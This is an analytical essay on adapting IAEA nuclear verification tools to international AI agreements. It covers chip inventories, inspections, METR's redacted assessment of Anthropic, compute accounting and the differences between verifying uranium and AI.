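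The most direct attempt to adapt the agency's tools to AI is Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Krawec listed 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate states and looked for two AI versions of each, one for model development and one for computing power. Krawec then judged how hard each version would be to build, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. The study discusses three tools in detail.

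| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, papers, company announcements and leaks | High | Needs nobody's consent |
| Voluntary reporting scheme | Companies publish more about computing power, safety tests and outside audits | Medium | Depends on the companies' goodwill |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | Needs a body with the power to demand it |

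These ratings measure how soon someone could start, not how much the tool would reveal. Krawec rates the hardware list low because no AI inspectorate exists. If governments created one, its inspectors would probably ask for the list first.

### Declaring chips and data centres

Companies train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. An inspectorate can count chips more easily than ideas or software, because chips are physical and expensive, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

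The proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cover only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small firms. This threshold serves roughly the same purpose as the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards. As in IAEA safeguards, inspectors would have to verify both correctness and completeness. For correctness, they would check that declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and comply with the rules. For completeness, they would check that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has a hidden one.

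An expanded declaration for AI might list every large data centre, its owner, its power supply and its chips, along with the major training projects under way. Chip makers and exporters would report their sales, as exporters of nuclear equipment do under Annex II of the Additional Protocol. Suppose exporters report sending 50,000 chips to a country over three years. Its data centres declare 44,000 in use, and records show that owners scrapped or resold another 3,500 abroad. The difference is

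50,000 − 44,000 − 3,500 = 2,500 chips

Chips are whole objects, like fuel assemblies, so measurement error cannot explain the gap. The gap may still have an innocent explanation, such as spares in a warehouse. But the inspectorate could ask a precise question about the missing chips, which would be enough for the kind of project Baker and colleagues have in mind.

An AI inspectorate would need to change Annex II before borrowing it. Annex II requires only exporters to report routinely, so an AI version would do better to copy the abandoned 1992 plan, under which importers would have reported too. Exporters can also take more than four months to report a shipment. An AI project could be over by then, so exporters would need to report chip sales within weeks.

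Governments and companies would have good reason to resist a full inventory, because it shows how much computing power a country has and where it is. That information would interest a rival's armed forces as well as a competitor. Krawec suggests keeping the lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. This would help with competitors, but it would do less for a government that expects its adversaries to sit on the inspectorate's board, a complaint Iran has made about the IAEA's board.

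An AI inspectorate would also have to account for chips that companies bought before any agreement began. IAEA inspectors faced this problem with plutonium in North Korea and enriched uranium in South Africa, and they solved it only where the government opened its production records. Manufacturers' sales records would give AI inspectors an independent figure to start from. Unrecorded chips should matter less with time, since they wear out and newer ones outperform them, whereas a hidden stock of plutonium stays usable for generations.

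Voluntary reporting could start sooner. Krawec points out that since 2019 developers have published "system cards", which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests, and suggests adding incident reports and detailed results of tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The IAEA's experience with voluntary reporting is only mildly encouraging, because the agency could not cross-check the equipment exports that states reported, and companies that report voluntarily also choose what to leave out.

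An outside reader with access to the underlying data can correct some of this. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and in August 2026 it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of one along with other internal data. The report included a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A nuclear inspector could settle a similar disagreement about enrichment with a mass spectrometer, whereas METR and Anthropic had to interpret evidence about how fast research was going.

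### Visits and what sets them off

An AI agreement could copy the Additional Protocol's distinction between declared sites and everywhere else. Inspectors could routinely visit the largest declared data centres, and ask to see another building if, for example, nobody could account for 2,500 chips.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes something close to this. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when something looked odd or a member state asked, and would visit the most important sites routinely. The three took part in a two-day research event, held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, that used the centre's database of arms control agreements.

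They also want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically because, they argue, governments tend not to demand a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected violator) when the suspect has a powerful ally. The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria, which is consistent with their argument.

Automatic triggers would produce false alarms. If a network watched 1,000 data centres, checked each one monthly and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, inspectors would make

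1,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 120

pointless visits a year. The IAEA manages nearly 3,000 field verifications a year, so this is affordable. A steady number of harmless visits might even be useful, because, as with complementary access, a routine visit accuses nobody. The political argument would not go away, however. It would move to the negotiations over where to set the trigger, and a government that worried about being caught would want it set high.

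Short notice would matter more in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. The Additional Protocol's 24 hours' notice was tolerable because uranium dust stays where it falls. A chip keeps no such trace of past computations, so inspectors would depend on records that the operator could not change afterwards, like those in the IAEA's electronic "mailbox". They would use short-notice visits mainly to check that the records matched the machines.

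### Protecting the weights

The best reason for a company or government to keep inspectors away from AI systems is that a person who copies a model's weights has the finished product. An inspector who sees a centrifuge may learn something about its design, but would still need years and a factory to build one. The risk of copying also applies to the training methods that give one AI company its lead over another.

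Hiring makes the problem worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The people best able to inspect an AI company would often be those its competitors wanted to hire.

Baker and colleagues would deal with this by showing inspectors less. The operator and the inspectorate would jointly guard a small cluster of computers. The agreed tests would run on the model there, and only the results would come out. This takes managed access further than covering a machine with a sheet, because an inspector could learn whether a model passes a test for dangerous knowledge of pathogens without receiving a copy of the model. Each side would have to trust hardware that the other had handled. Nobody had built such a cluster when Baker and colleagues wrote,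 and they list the task among the unsolved problems.

Until such equipment exists, inspectors would have to rely on ordinary confidentiality. An AI agreement should also copy the Additional Protocol's condition that managed access must not stop inspectors from answering their question.

### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the closest things so far to an inspection of a leading AI company. The evaluators wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. That is nearly 140 person-days, almost three times what the model safeguards agreement allows for inspecting a reactor in a year. METR held about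 15 interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

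Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

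A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. Details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors speed up theirs, which is what worried people about the findings. But a right to remove anything confidential also covers evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not use the redactions to hide criticism. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, it published its disagreement about the warning threshold at the same time, and White wrote that the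 company broadly agreed with the assessment. Even so, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have read it differently.

The IAEA also keeps its evaluations of states secret. A state can shield a machine from inspectors, but it cannot edit what the Director General tells the Board about it, and the Board can act on what it learns. Anthropic, by contrast, controlled what METR could publish, and the parliamentary committee, the nearest equivalent to a Board, had no more access than the public did.

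An AI inspectorate could therefore let the company propose redactions to the published version while a small group of cleared officials read everything. Choosing those officials would be hard if their governments also hosted competing companies. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) argues that countries without leading AI laboratories make better verifiers, because they have no company to favour and no advanced programme that a rival's secrets could improve. It proposes Australia, but concedes that China would not regard an American ally as neutral.

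Access like METR's also lasts only as long as the company wants it. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily on two occasions and stopped both times.

### Looking for traces of computing

With satellite images and chip sales as clues, inspectors could probably find an undeclared data centre of 10,000 AI chips more easily than the IAEA could find a small enrichment plant. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the data centre needs 14 megawatts. That is more than 100 times the 123 kilowatts estimated earlier for a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Builders have to bring in power lines and install cooling, and both show up in satellite images. Krawec suggests studying how well radar and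 thermal images can reveal what a data centre is doing.

The work done inside a data centre is harder to identify. A particle of 90% uranium-235 can come only from enrichment, but a building that draws 14 megawatts might be training a forbidden model, answering questions from the users of a permitted one or running a bank's computers. Australia alone has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, according to the Lowy Institute. Its article cites promising early results which suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing, and recommends testing this at scale in working data centres. Such a pattern would still be more like a weak indicator in the IAEA's physical model than like a uranium particle, because it would show the type of computing but not what the model could do.

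The electricity used for computing leaves no physical trace in the building, so somebody has to measure it at the time. In South Korea, by contrast, inspectors found two particles from a nuclear experiment 15 years after it took place. This difference is an argument for permanent instruments, which international organisations have tended to favour anyway. In the Uppsala data, their inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors that governments sent to check on each other.

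Inside a declared data centre, meters could support a kind of accountancy. The number of operations that a cluster performs is

C = N × P × u × t

where N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each, u the share of that speed that the work achieves, and t the time. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of it for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

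If the operator's declared projects add up to 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, then 5 × 10²⁴ are unaccounted for. Whether this is suspicious depends on the error in the inspectors' estimate. If they know u only to within 5 percentage points, the estimate is uncertain by one part in eight, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the gap is weak evidence of undeclared computing.

The error grows with the size of the site, as it does at large reprocessing plants. For 300,000 of the same chips, an uncertainty of one part in eight comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. So at a big enough data centre, power meters alone could miss the training of an advanced model.

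Because meters are not enough, Baker and colleagues would combine them with partial re-runs, in which inspectors repeat some of the declared training on trusted machines and check whether they get the same result. Other devices would record the data passing between chips, or the chips would log their own work. These records would be much closer to swipe samples than meter readings are, because they would identify the activity. Unlike the dust that inspectors swipe, they would exist only where someone had installed the equipment.

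### Putting the evidence together

Krawec's most feasible proposal is a database of open-source information on AI, modelled on the IAEA's. The agency's system takes in new items twice a day, and each analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day checking the items on the countries they follow.

A similar database for AI would collect model releases, research papers, patents, company disclosures and shipping information on chips. Independent researchers could run it, and Krawec would make it public. However, companies choose what to announce and can keep their best models private for months. The database would probably miss purchases as ordinary as Iraq's iron castings, though it might catch something like Egypt's published papers. It would cost little, and researchers could use it to identify questions, but they could not answer many of them unless somebody had the right to go and ask.

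For this reason Krawec recommends overlapping streams of information, like the IAEA's: open sources, company disclosures, and measurements or inspections by outsiders. Baker and colleagues go further and propose six layers of verification, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. The table's last column adds the nearest nuclear equivalent.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | Nearest nuclear tool |
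|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log the work that each chip does, for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing | Unattended instruments |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Cameras |
| Analogue sensors | Compare power use with declared computing, and re-run parts of it | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers | Material balance |
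| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | None in the Additional Protocol |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Depends on how well people lie | Voluntary interviews, as in South Africa |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence of any violation | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check | Third-party information |

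Two of these would give AI inspectors something that the Additional Protocol does not give nuclear ones. The IAEA had to ask Iran for interviews as a favour. Staff are an obvious source in a field where a large project needs many skilled people. If each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is

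1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each of 20 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret program, the chance that at least one of them reports it is only 0.18. Iraq's case suggests that 1% may be too high where people fear their government, since the defector who described Iraq's separators came forward only after the country had lost a war.

Baker and colleagues describe the verification layers as "largely independent" and think that a complete version of any one of them could verify compliance alone. Their independence is doubtful for the layers that rely on people. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if everyone involved stays loyal, so having both adds less than it seems to. The technical layers fail for different reasons, so combining human and technical layers is worth more than having several of one kind.

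Parts of the proposal also still need research. Its designers found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that governments could get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress on building them and testing them against attack. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering could start much earlier. An inspectorate set up soon would therefore have to rely on people and paperwork, with rather less physical evidence than the IAEA has.

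Acquisition path analysis would help an AI inspectorate decide where to focus. Analysts would list the ways a state could obtain a model the agreement prohibits.

| Path | Where inspectors would concentrate |
|---|---|
| Undeclared training in a declared data centre | Chip logs, network taps, sensors and re-runs |
| Training in an undeclared data centre | Chip sales, construction, power supplies and intelligence |
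| Training on rented computers abroad | Declarations and customer records from the country that has the chips |
| Copying a finished model | Security at the company that made it |

Training takes months, so for a country that already had the chips, nearly every path here would count as near-term by the IAEA's standard, and analysts would need finer divisions to set priorities. The last path hardly fits the method, because it has no slow step for inspectors to watch and a successful copy leaves the original in place.

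### Who would do the inspecting

Two teams at the April event analysed the Uppsala database, which contains 99 verification mechanisms from arms control agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties. In 58 of those, the parties inspected each other. In treaties with more than two parties, an international organisation did the inspecting in 47% of cases.

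Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. The researchers take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when a visit is adversarial, which is a reasonable reading of a small number of cases. However, the figures describe what negotiators wrote into treaties and don't show which inspectors caught more violations.

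The teams make different recommendations from the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges insufficient for AI and want a new international organisation. They would model it on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, because that body has experience with private industry. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, and eventually build an international inspectorate. The right choice depends largely on how many countries the agreement has to bind. An agreement between the United States and China might work without a secretariat, but one covering every country with a large data centre would need one.

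All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that an AI treaty with many members should include similar terms. These may be among the more valuable terms in an AI agreement, since foreign intelligence found the hidden sites in Iraq and Syria.

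### Where uranium and computing differ

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that dual use is a harder problem for AI than for chemical weapons, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Their example of a chemical weapon is sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. Uranium is more like AI, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But nuclear inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring enrichment, and governments agreed long ago that 20% and 90% enrichment differ. No similar measurement distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might verify perfectly that a developer had kept to a technical limit without anybody knowing whether the limit made the world safer.

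Material accountancy would also not work for AI models, because copying a model leaves no shortage in the inventory, as removing plutonium does. Inspectors could still verify how many chips exist and what declared clusters have done with them, but they could not use an inventory to show that no model had been taken. An AI agreement is therefore easier to verify while a model is being made than afterwards, which is a reason to limit training and makes a ban on possession look close to unenforceable.

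Progress in algorithms may be the most damaging difference. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, if training a model takes 10,000 chips three months today, getting the same result in the same time would take about 1,700 chips next year, 280 the year after and 46 the year after that. If the significant quantity of plutonium had shrunk as quickly, it would have dropped from 8 kg to 37 grams in three years, and inspectors would have had to guard every laboratory. Kaplan, writing from inside a company, likewise attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms.

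The inspectorate could lower its threshold every year, but it would soon be counting chips in universities and ordinary businesses. More realistically, the agreement would restrain the most advanced models but not the spread of older abilities. Developers at the frontier still want all the chips they can get, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting chips would then delay new abilities, and governments would have to use that time to prepare for when those abilities become widely available.

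Pachocki's proposal avoids part of this problem by limiting a result, pretraining loss, instead of an input. Such a limit does not become looser when algorithms improve. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan counts three drawbacks of this kind that a complete system would have to make up for.

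Technical rules for AI would quickly become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months and expect inspection procedures to need constant revision. The IAEA's Board had the power to amend Annex II but long neglected it, which suggests that permission to update a list is not enough. An AI agreement might do better with lists that expire after a year or two unless members renew them, although a member that wanted fewer controls could then block the renewal.

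The remaining difference is political. The United States and China have the leading AI companies, and as nuclear-weapon states they accept IAEA inspection only where they choose to. If an AI inspectorate gave them the same choice, it couldn't require inspections in the two countries where they matter most. Either country could also use its Security Council veto to block enforcement.

Nuclear-weapon states have accepted intrusive inspection when they got the same access in return. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For the two leading AI powers, that exchange is a closer precedent than anything in the Additional Protocol. However, missiles were easier to verify than AI would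 be, because any missile large enough to matter had to leave through the factory gate.
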